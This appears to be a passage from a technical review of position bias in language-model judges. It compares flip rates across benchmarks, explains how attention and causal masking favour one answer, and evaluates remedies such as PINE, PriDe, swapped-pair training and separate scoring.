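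A single model can also favour different positions on different pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on the summaries, so its overall preference could reverse on a new set with a different mix of pairs. The direction of a preference is therefore best treated as a property of the judge, the prompt and the set of pairs together.

### One judge on several measures

GPT-4o-mini took part in most of these studies, so its results show how much the choice of test and measure matters.

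| Pairs | What the study measured | Result for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | distance of the first-choice share from one half | 0.047 |
| MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | flip rate | 12.7% |
| JudgeBench (Norman and colleagues) | flip rate | 38.0% |
| Easy set (Feng and colleagues) | verdicts that did not reverse exactly | 16.4% |
| Hard set (Feng and colleagues) | verdicts that did not reverse exactly | 50.2% |
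| News summaries (*BayesJudge*) | order-sensitive pairs | 329, or 33% if the total was 1,000 |

The figures in the first and fifth rows can both be correct, although the first alone suggests that GPT-4o-mini is nearly free of position bias and the fifth alone suggests that it is no better than a coin toss. Opposite preferences can cancel out in the first figure, which is based on varied answers. The fifth covers every inconsistency, including ties and random changes, and is based on answers of similar quality.

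Combining results from different studies into one ranking would therefore favor judges that were tested on easy material. The choice of test can also reverse the order of two judges. Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better than GPT-4o-mini on MT-Bench (0.041 versus 0.047), but had almost three times as many order-sensitive pairs on the summaries.

A ranking of judges by one measure on one set of pairs may not hold for other tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the flip rate on JudgeBench was 0.58 times the rate on MT-Bench, while Llama 3.3 70B's JudgeBench rate was 3.3 times its MT-Bench rate.

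### Larger models and newer releases

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) examined what happens when a user replaces a judge with a larger or newer one. They tested four Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They measured order effects with LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the wrong answer often looks more appealing than the right one.

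The smallest Qwen model changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the order changed. The four MiniMax releases did so on 11.7% to 14.7%, and the latest, M2.7, had the highest rate. LLMBar has 419 pairs, so each rate has a standard error of at least 1.6 points. The three-point difference between the lowest and highest MiniMax rates could therefore easily be chance, and it doesn't show that the newest version got worse. The rates also show no sign that three rounds of upgrades reduced the bias.

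Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to have lower flip rates (correlation −0.957). Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because when one answer is correct and a judge picks a different one in each order, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that flips on 32% of pairs can therefore be right in at most 84% of its verdicts. The smallest Qwen model was right only 46.3% of the time, so it must also have chosen the wrong answer in both orders for many pairs.

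A model's size alone is a poor predictor of its consistency. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was more consistent than Qwen3-30B on both sets, although Qwen3-235B was more consistent than either. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word, which may be why it did no better than the smaller one.

The 21-judge comparison includes several generations of the same product lines:

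| Product line | Earlier releases | Latest release tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI main models | GPT-4o 0.045, GPT-4.1 0.053 | GPT-5.4 0.083 |
| OpenAI mini models | GPT-4o-mini 0.047, GPT-4.1-mini 0.050 | GPT-5.4-mini 0.013 |
| Google Gemini Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.002 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 0.008 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.015 |

In three of the four model lines, the latest release split its choices less evenly between the first and second answers than its predecessors did. The judges still became more accurate. For example, OpenAI's main models chose the correct answer in 67% of JudgeBench pairs with GPT-4o, 75% with GPT-4.1 and 81% with GPT-5.4.

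The comparison may be unfair to the newer models. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but don't list Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models run this way. The difference between the two Gemini models could therefore come from the reasoning setting rather than the model version. A test of the strongest models as people use them would leave reasoning on, report the direction of any bias, and repeat each pair in the same order.

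### People judging the same kinds of pairs

Feng and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 of their questions. The students averaged 7.3 minutes per pair in the easy set and 10.4 minutes in the hard set. Their verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs, about twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, and on 33.2% of hard pairs, eight percentage points above Gemini's rate.

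But the two numbers measure different things. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, while different students judged the two orders of each pair so that nobody could remember their earlier verdict. If two students chose different answers because their tastes differed, the pair counted as inconsistent even if order affected neither of them.

Ordinary disagreement between people could produce these rates. On MT-Bench, pairs of human judges agreed 63% of the time if ties count as verdicts and 81% if they don't. The students could therefore have had anything from no position bias to a considerable one.

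A third student for each pair would help separate the two, much as repeated runs do for a language model. Two students would see the answers in one order, chosen at random, and the third would see them reversed. The excess disagreement between opposite orders is again (p − q)², averaged over the pairs, where p and q now describe a randomly chosen student.

Even a substantial bias produces only a small excess of disagreement, because the excess is the square of the difference between p and q. Suppose students disagree on 30% of pairs when they see the answers in the same order and 33% when they see them in opposite orders. That excess of 3 points corresponds to a difference between p and q of about 17 points. With 750 pairs (every pair for 50 questions), the standard error of the excess would be around 2.4 points, so the experiment could easily miss an effect of this size. If most students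 leaned the same way, the share of verdicts favoring the first answer would reveal the bias more easily, and the researchers could calculate it from the verdicts they already have.

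## Causes of position bias in language models and changes that act on them

Position bias in a language model can arise during training, while the model reads the two answers, or when it turns its comparison into a letter such as A or B. Researchers have proposed remedies for each source of bias. Several make verdicts much more consistent without making them more accurate.

### How attention treats the two answers

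A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its representation. The representations pass through a series of layers, and in each layer a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each one. Nearly all current models use causal masking, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as a network of one-way links through which information from the first token can reach every other token.

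Suppose a judge model reads answer X and then answer Y. The representations of X's tokens contain nothing about Y, because Y comes later, but those of Y's tokens can include a comparison with X. The verdict comes at the end and draws on both sets of representations. Swapping the answers reverses these roles, so the model performs a different calculation on the same two texts.

Causal masking can also give early text more influence. The table shows how much each token in a three-token text contributes to the third token's representation if every token attends equally to itself and all tokens before it.

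| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After 2 layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After 3 layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The first token's share grows because its representation contains only itself, while the second token's representation already contains some of the first. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this happens regardless of the text, as long as the model's weights stay within certain bounds. After t layers, the share of the token in position j (for any j above 1) is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. This limit shrinks faster for later tokens, and with enough layers the first token's share approaches 100%.

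That result leaves out position encodings, which tell the model how far apart two tokens are. The most common, RoPE, rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to its position, so the match between two tokens tends to weaken as the distance between them grows. This favours nearby text, and the second answer is nearer the verdict than the first. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues found that deeper layers strengthened the bias toward early text and that distance-based encodings partly offset it.

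Real models also add each layer's output to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so later tokens keep some of their own content. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its analysis and finds that the first token doesn't have to dominate. Influence is often U-shaped, with tokens at the beginning and end having more than those in the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the gap between predicted and measured influence was about 85% smaller than with simpler versions of the calculation.

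This work explains why a verdict can depend on order, but it doesn't predict which answer will benefit. If the first answer contains an error, extra weight on its text could count against it. The direction of the bias also varies between models that all use causal masking. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested chat models from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 series on RewardBench. The model with 4 billion parameters was right on 29.5% of pairs when the correct answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The model with 110 billion parameters was right on 87.2% when the correct answer came first and 75.7% when it came second.

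### Making attention independent of order

Wang and colleagues also propose PINE, which changes the attention step so that the model treats both answers the same way. It lets the tokens of each answer attend to the other answer, while tokens within an answer still attend only to earlier ones. It then assigns new positions so that whichever answer the model is processing comes second. For the text that follows the answers, including the verdict, PINE calculates each answer's relevance without position encodings and places the more relevant answer closer to that text.

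None of these steps uses the order of the answers on the page, so swapping the answers can't change the output. The proof assumes that each answer's text stays the same when it moves. If the labels A and B stay fixed to the positions, a swap gives each answer a different label, and a preference for one label could still reverse the verdict.

PINE needs no further training, but it does need access to the model's internal calculations, so it suits models that users can run themselves. These are results for six of them on the reasoning pairs in RewardBench:

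| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average of the two | Random order, as reported | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
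| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with ordinary judging in random order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. That comparison probably overstates PINE's benefit. When the order is random, about half the pairs appear in each order, so accuracy should be close to the average of the first two columns, but for Llama 3 8B it was lower than both. Chance is unlikely to explain this, so something else about those runs may have differed.

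PINE scores about 3.5 points higher than the average of the two answer orders with Llama 3 70B, 6.5 higher with Qwen 2.5 72B, barely higher with Llama 3 8B, and nearly 7 lower with Qwen 1.5 72B. Across all of RewardBench, its score is within two points of that average for seven of the nine models tested.

The small gain for Llama 3 8B is about what the log-odds model predicts. Accuracies of 80.3% and 66.0% correspond to a correctness strength of 1.03 and a position strength of 0.37. If the position strength were zero, the judge's accuracy would be about 74%, less than a percentage point above its average with the bias.

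Removing the effect of order can also make a judge less accurate. Parallel Context Windows, an older method, removes it by giving both answers the same positions and blocking attention between them, but the blocking also makes the answers harder to compare. With this method, Llama 3 8B judged only 56.5% of the reasoning pairs correctly.

With two answers, PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging, which is roughly the time needed to judge each pair in both orders. On the reasoning pairs, Llama 3 8B was 73.4% accurate with PINE and 69.0% accurate when averaged over both orders, but on the whole benchmark the difference was less than a percentage point. PINE has a clearer advantage when there are many texts. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as an ordinary run, while trying every possible order would be impossible.

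### A preference for a label

A judge that gives its verdict as a letter may be more likely to produce "A" than "B", whatever the answers contain. Changing how the model reads the answers may not remove this preference, because it can arise when the model chooses its output. In 2023, for example, Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants without moving their answers, and Claude-v1's strong preference for the first answer disappeared.

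An experimenter has to vary label and position independently to separate a preference for one from a preference for the other. For example, X's merits might add 1 to its log-odds of being chosen over Y, while appearing first adds 0.5, appearing second subtracts 0.5, the label B adds 0.8 and the label A subtracts 0.8.

| X's place | X's label | Log-odds of choosing X | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
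| first | A | 0.7 | 67% |
| first | B | 2.3 | 91% |
| second | A | −0.3 | 43% |
| second | B | 1.3 | 79% |

An ordinary swap uses only the top and bottom rows, so the judge seems to slightly prefer the second answer. Across all four rows, the log-odds average 1.5 when X comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. Half the difference, 0.5, is the true effect of coming first. The log-odds average 0.2 when X is labeled A and 1.8 when it is labeled B, so the same calculation gives a label effect of 0.8.

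A drawback of this design is that the judge may react to the unusual placement of answer B above answer A. Labels without a natural order avoid this problem, although a judge may prefer one of those too. The order in which the question lists the options also influences the judge, and testing it too would double the number of arrangements to eight.

PriDe, a method that Chujie Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023 for multiple-choice questions, removes a model's label preference after the model has answered. It treats the probability of each label as the product of a prior (how likely the model is to produce that label regardless of content) and a judgment of the content. To estimate the prior, it moves the answer options among the labels on a small sample of questions and averages the results, which cancels out the effect of content. It then divides the model's label probabilities on the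 other questions by this prior, so those questions need only one run each.

If a judge comparing two answers gives label A a probability of 80% in one order and 50% when the answers are swapped, the odds of A are 4 and 1. Their geometric mean is 2, so the judge favors label A over label B by 2 to 1, regardless of content. If the judge then gives A a probability of 60% on a new pair, the odds are 1.5. Dividing by 2 to correct for the bias gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%, and the verdict changes to B.

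The labels stay in place while the contents move, so this prior combines the preferences for label and position. That doesn't matter for correcting verdicts, but the prior can't be used to tell which preference caused the bias. The method also assumes that a similar prior applies to every question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the first summary on some pairs and the second on others, so a single prior would correct only its small net preference and leave most of those reversals uncorrected.

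### Training judges to ignore position

Training could create a position bias as well as remove one. For example, much training text contains drafts followed by corrections, so a model may learn to treat later text as more reliable. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a related bias in which a judge favours the second of two answers because a phrase between them, such as "let me think about it", makes the second look like a correction of the first.

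The simplest way to train against position bias is to show the model each pair in both orders. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) did this in *JudgeLM* to train judges on GPT-4's scores. For each training pair, they added a copy with the answers and their scores swapped. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,500 training examples, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose from 73.5% to 78.9%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

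When Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on more data, using 100,000 examples without swapping, consistency rose to 82.6% and agreement with GPT-4 to 83.7%. Swapped copies teach the model that order is irrelevant, but add no new information about which answers are good. They can also reinforce GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 85.8% of pairs, and when its verdict depended on order, a swapped copy teaches the new judge to repeat that verdict in both orders.

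Reinforcement learning can reward consistency more directly. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They used 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. In 17,000 pairs, the worse answer responded to a distorted version of the user's request, and in the other 5,000 it was a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. One version of the judge was rewarded for each correct verdict, while another was rewarded only if it chose the better answer in both orders.

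The table shows results on a test set of 12,700 pairs with objectively correct answers. Its last two columns follow from the published accuracies.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in only one order | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| each pair in one random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| each pair in both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
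| reward only if right in both orders | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Showing both orders during training made almost no difference here, in contrast to the result for JudgeLM. The stricter reward made the judge more consistent, reducing the flip rate from 36.8% to 28.7%. But accuracy didn't improve, because the verdicts that became consistent were wrong about as often as they were right. Compared with ordinary training on both orders, the judge was right in both orders on an extra 4.8% of pairs and wrong in both on an extra 5.8%.

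Whitehouse and colleagues also report a measure that counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. The stricter reward looks like a clear improvement by that measure. The measure suits a user who discards inconsistent verdicts, but it gives the same score to a pair judged correctly in only one order as to a pair judged wrongly in both.

Training can also reverse the direction of the bias. On 350 pairs from JudgeBench, the untrained model was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training with the stricter reward, its accuracy in those orders was 52.3% and 64.6%. The gap halved, but the model now did better in the second order.

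Zhou and colleagues extend this kind of training to several biases at once. They create worse answers with a feature that judges tend to favor, such as a citation or a confident tone, and train the judge to prefer the better answer anyway. They report less bias overall, with general ability largely preserved. But their benchmark covers 12 kinds of bias, so the overall improvement could come mostly from biases other than position. Swapping the order of two answers also doesn't change their text, so a method that trains on altered answers may not work as well for position bias.

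### Models that return only probabilities

Typed decision models, which came into use as judges in 2026, give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Most are language models that their developers have fine-tuned for this purpose. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared eight of them with seven ordinary language-model judges. To test position bias, they swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs. They took the share of verdicts that changed after the swap and subtracted the share that changed when a judge saw the same prompt again, which removes most of the random inconsistency.

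All eight decision models were biased. The excess was 8 percentage points for Jev, one of the least affected, and 24 for Tev1, the most affected. The five ordinary judges from 2026 had an excess of at most 6 points. Every prompt told the judges to ignore the order of the answers, so an instruction alone doesn't remove the bias.

One comparison suggests that the bias can return when a developer converts a language model into a decision model. Clef is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five ordinary judges. Qwen3.8-27B had a position bias of no more than 6 points, but Clef's was larger than Jev's. Lukassen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the fine-tuning, the request format, the lack of an explanation or the way the model reports its verdict.

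Six of the eight decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again, so order caused almost all of their reversals after a swap. Across most of the study's tests, including position, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A user could therefore send only the uncertain pairs to a second judge.

### Reasoning and reading out the verdict

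A judge that explains itself before choosing might be expected to depend less on order. The evidence for this is thin. Zhu and colleagues compared a judge that gave its scores first with one that wrote its explanation first. The explanation made the bias look much smaller, but hardly changed how often the judge was inconsistent:

| | Scores first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent, favouring first place | 19.8% | 15.1% |
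| Inconsistent, favouring second place | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Inconsistent in total | 26.6% | 25.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.9% | 75.5% |

If there were no ties, the first-choice share would have fallen from 56.6% to 52.2%. Someone who looked only at that drop would conclude that reasoning had removed most of the bias. The model was small and dates from 2023, so models since trained to reason at length may behave differently.

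Language models calculate a probability for each possible verdict before producing one, but a user who sees only the verdict loses this information. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the most likely verdict with the probability-weighted average of all possible verdicts. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

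If the judge has only two options and sees a pair once, taking its verdict and using its probabilities give the same winner, but the two methods can differ when the user combines runs in both orders. Suppose a judge gives X a probability of 90% when X stands first and 40% when it stands second. The two verdicts contradict each other and amount to a tie, but the average probability is 65%, which favours X. With Llama 3.1 8B choosing between answers without reasoning first, averaging the probabilities raised accuracy on RewardBench from 58.9% to 68.6%. Both figures come from the same runs, so the judge was just as sensitive to order as before. The gain came from using the strength of its preference in each order.

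Reasoning tends to make these probabilities more extreme. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, the average spread of its verdicts (their standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Averaging therefore helped less after reasoning. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 89.7% to 90.5% without reasoning, but only from 88.4% to 88.6% with it. Extreme probabilities also limit methods like PriDe. If a judge gives A a probability of 99.8% after reasoning, halving the odds only lowers that to 99.6%.

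The judge can also reason about each pair several times and take a vote. Whitehouse and colleagues used 32 attempts per pair, which raised the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter judge from 59.2% to 61.9% and made it right in both orders more often. Voting reduces random variation between attempts, but it won't correct a judge that favours the first answer in most of them.

### Scoring each answer alone

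A judge that scores each answer in a separate run can't favour one because of its position. The answer with the higher score wins. Asking for both scores in one prompt can still produce position bias, because one answer comes first.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge on the same pairs as their other models, rewarding it when the better answer received the higher score. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B scored the correct answer higher on 53.8% of the test pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%. They conclude that it outperformed the judges that compared answers directly, the best of which was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs.

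But if a tie counts as half right, because a random guess would be right half the time, scoring each answer separately is 58.5% accurate. The judges that compared answers directly averaged 58.3% and 58.8%. Separate scoring therefore removed the dependence on order while barely changing accuracy. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 71.9% for separate scoring and 72.6% for direct comparison.

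Ties are the main practical drawback of scoring answers one at a time. When Wang, Zhang and Choi took the most likely score on a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave equal scores on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama 3.1 8B on 35%. Averaging over the whole probability distribution separated many of these pairs, and picked the better answer in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's. The better method also depends on the judge. GPT-4o did better when it compared answers directly (90.5% against 88.0%), while Llama 3.1 8B did better when it scored them one at a time (79.3% against 76.8%).

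Single scoring and PINE are hard to apply to debates with sequential turns, because the order of the speeches is meaningful. A rebuttal makes little sense to a judge who hasn't read the speech it answers. With simultaneous turns, PINE could treat the two speeches in a round as interchangeable while keeping the rounds in sequence.

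## The size of order effects beside the pull of the correct answer

A position bias does the most harm when it is large compared with the judge's ability to recognise the right answer. The log-odds model puts both on one scale, but fitting it requires questions with known correct answers and a separate accuracy for each order. Many of the studies described so far report only an overall accuracy or a flip rate.

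### Calculating g and d from two accuracies

In the Brown University experiment with detective stories, Liu and colleagues found that participants were correct 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first side 63% of the time when it was right and 59% of the time when it was wrong. The log-odds of the two accuracies are 0.53 and −0.36. The effect of speaking first, g, is half their difference, or about 0.45, and the effect of being right, d, is half their sum, or about 0.08. Speaking first therefore multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.6, and being right multiplied them by about 1.1.

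If about half of the 369 participants judged each order and their verdicts were independent, the margin of error is about 0.2. So d could easily be zero, but g could not. In the 72 judgments of debates without persuasive techniques, accuracies of 75% and 32% give a g of 0.93 and a d of 0.17, with a larger margin of error of about 0.5.

The speaking order never changed within a story, so differences in difficulty between stories can distort the estimate of the position effect, g. If d1 is the average correctness strength in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and d2 is the average in the other two, then half the sum of the log-odds is (d1 + d2)/2, the average correctness strength over all four stories. Half the difference is g + (d1 − d2)/2, which equals g only if d1 and d2 are equal. The finding that the truth had little pull is therefore sounder than the finding that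 position had a lot. If position had no effect, d1 would be 0.53 and d2 would be −0.36, meaning that the wrong side made the more convincing case in the second pair of stories.

By the same arithmetic, using a persuasive technique added about 0.35 to a side's log-odds. Participants chose the side using one 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The confound doesn't affect this figure much, because each side of every story used the techniques in some debates. On these estimates, jargon, padding and fallacies helped a debater about four times as much as being right did.

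### Judges of answer pairs

The researchers who proposed PINE published accuracy in each order for several language models on RewardBench, so g and d follow directly:

| Judge | RewardBench pairs | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 4B | all | 29.5% | 76.6% | −1.03 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | all | 87.2% | 75.7% | 0.39 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | reasoning | 80.3% | 66.0% | 0.37 | 1.03 |
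| Llama 3 70B | reasoning | 87.8% | 80.3% | 0.28 | 1.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | reasoning | 93.7% | 76.0% | 0.77 | 1.93 |

Only the smallest model resembles the Brown participants in having a position strength (g) several times its correctness strength (d). In the other models, d is at least two and a half times g. Qwen 2.5 72B is the best judge in the table and also has the strongest preference for first place. The gap between its two accuracies is only 3 points wider than Llama 3 8B's, but its g is twice as large.

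These models date from 2024 or earlier, and most RewardBench pairs are easy for current models. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* to test judges on harder material. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each. Because one model wrote both answers, the judge can't rely on differences in style. The set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

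Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer twice, or once with a tie in the other order, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. GPT-4o, asked only to name the better answer, scored 50.9%. Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but that comparison understates GPT-4o's skill, because a judge that chose an answer at random each time would score 25% under this rule. A judge that always picked the first answer would score zero, and a guessing judge would score 50% only if it kept the same guess in both orders.

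The published scores don't give accuracy in each order, but it can be calculated from the appendix for two judges that never declared a tie, both trained from Llama 3.1 models by Skywork, a Chinese AI company. Of 350 pairs, the 70-billion-parameter judge was right in both orders on 201 and changed its verdict on 64, which leaves 85 on which it was wrong in both orders. It chose answer A in 390 of its 700 verdicts. Each consistent pair contributes one A and one B, so the 286 consistent pairs account for 286 of the As. The other 104 must come from 52 pairs on which it chose A both times, and on the remaining 12 inconsistent pairs it chose B both times.

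If A was always the answer shown first, this judge was right on 253 pairs (72.3%) when the correct answer came first and 213 (60.9%) when it came second, which gives a g of 0.26 and a d of 0.70. The 8-billion-parameter version was right 62.3% and 63.4% of the time in the same two orders, for a g of −0.02 and a d of 0.53. Its verdict still changed with the order on 66 pairs, slightly more than for the larger judge. Its g is near zero only because these reversals nearly cancelled out, with 31 favouring the first answer and 35 the second.

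An ordinary Mistral 7B model comes close to the opposite extreme. Asked only to name the better answer, it chose A in 624 of 700 verdicts. It must therefore have chosen A in both orders on at least 274 of the 350 pairs, which implies a position strength g of about 2.1 or more. The judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained to be consistent was less extreme even before training. Its two accuracies on JudgeBench were then 67.4% and 42.3%, which correspond to a position strength of 0.52 (ignoring its direction) and a correctness strength of 0.21. Training halved the position strength to 0.26 and raised the correctness strength to 0.35.

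### What a flip rate can and cannot show

A flip rate and an overall accuracy are enough to set limits on g and d, because the accuracies in the two orders can't differ by more than the flip rate. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B was right on 66.4% of JudgeBench pairs and flipped on 25.3%. If every flip favoured the same position, its accuracies in the two orders would be about 79% and 54%, g would be 0.59 in one direction or the other, and d would be 0.74. If the flips were evenly divided between the positions, g would be zero and d would be 0.68.

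So the judge's correctness strength is about 0.7 in either case, but its position strength could be zero or almost as large. For GPT-4o-mini, which flipped on 38% of the pairs, the position strength g could be as large as 0.96 in either direction, while the correctness strength d lies between 0.74 and 0.91, so we can't tell which influenced it more. These limits also assume that the correct answer came first about half the time when Norman and colleagues measured accuracy, and that ties made little difference.

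JudgeBench scores have risen a lot since the first tests. In Tan and colleagues' results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest setting. In tests in March and April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 95.6% of the pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 96.4%, even with Gemini's built-in reasoning switched off. The 2026 tests took one verdict per pair and left out ties, which makes high scores easier to get. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in them, but at best 56.6% under the earlier, stricter rule. Most of the rise is still real, because no change of scoring rule would lift GPT-4o near 96%.

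If a judge has little position bias, an accuracy of 96% implies a d of about 3.2. A g of 0.5 would then change its accuracy only to between about 94% and 98%.

### The quality gap between the answers

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies when answer order affects verdicts rather than how often judges are right. The main experiment in its latest version, from November 2025, covers 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. For each of 80 MT-Bench questions in eight categories, the judges compared answers from 30 models with one from Vicuna-13B. For each of 112 questions in 14 categories from DevBench, a collection of software-development tasks, they compared answers from ten models with one written by a person. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 4,800 verdicts on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench.

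They used three measures. Repetition stability is the average share of verdicts that agree with the judge's most common choice when it sees the same prompt three times. Position consistency is the share of pairs with the same result in both orders. Preference fairness runs from −1, if the judge always favours the first answer, to 1, if it always favours the second. Its formula simplifies to S − F, where S is the share of pairs on which the reversal favoured second place and F is the share on which it favoured first. A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as a reversal here.

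The table shows eight judges. The last, Llama 4 Scout, comes from an additional test of newer open models.

| Judge | MT-Bench: consistent | MT-Bench: S − F | DevBench: consistent | DevBench: S − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 0.22 | 69% | 0.29 |
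| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 0.06 | 76% | −0.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 0.05 | 12% | 0.88 |

Llama 4 Scout was one of the more consistent judges on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it favoured the second answer in nearly nine in ten pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no net preference for either position on MT-Bench, but on DevBench nearly all its reversals favoured the second answer.

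Capable judges have high repetition stability, meaning they usually give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated in the same order. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that position bias isn't a result of random variation. That is broadly right, but chance still accounts for part of the inconsistency. With three trials, the probability that two identical runs disagree is about twice the difference between the stability score and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stability of 0.96 therefore means that about 8% of its verdicts would change on a second run in the same order. It was inconsistent on 18% of pairs after a swap, so order added about 10 points. GPT-4o was almost perfectly stable, so order caused nearly all of its 24% inconsistency.

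The main finding of Shi and colleagues is that judges were more consistent when the quality gap, meaning how much better one answer is than the other, was larger. They measured the gap as the distance from one half of a model's win rate against a fixed opponent, counting ties and contradictory verdicts as half a win. For every judge in the main experiment, consistency was lowest when the win rate was near one half and rose towards both ends. The preference for one position also tended to shrink as the gap grew, clearly for the Claude models but hardly at all for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The judge and the type of task mattered too, but prompt length added almost nothing.

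Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because the gap and the consistency are calculated from the same verdicts. A judge that contradicted itself on every pair would give both sides a win rate of one half, and so a gap of zero, even if one answer was far better. If there are no ties, the share of contradictory pairs can be at most 1 − 2δ, where δ is the gap. That limit is 20% of pairs for a gap of 0.4 and 80% for a gap of 0.1.

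Feng and colleagues' easy and hard sets don't have this problem, because the difference in quality came from which models were chosen to write the answers. Every judge in their comparison was less consistent on the hard set, though chance accounts for some of the drop in consistency.

Neither MT-Bench nor DevBench as used here comes with a verified correct answer for each pair, so g and d can't be calculated from Shi and colleagues' results. But the log-odds model predicts the pattern they found. Here is a judge with a fixed g of 0.5 on pairs of increasing ease:

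| d | Right when the correct answer is first | Right when it is second | First-choice share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 55% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 52% |

When d is below 0.5, the judge is more likely to choose whichever answer comes first, even if it is wrong. When d is above 0.5, the judge is more likely to choose the correct answer in either order. If a judge always gives its likelier verdict, as a model does at temperature zero, swapping the order always changes the verdict when the size of d is smaller than g and never does when it is larger. This includes cases where d is negative because the judge favors the wrong answer, so a judge with a strong enough preference for that answer will choose it in both orders.

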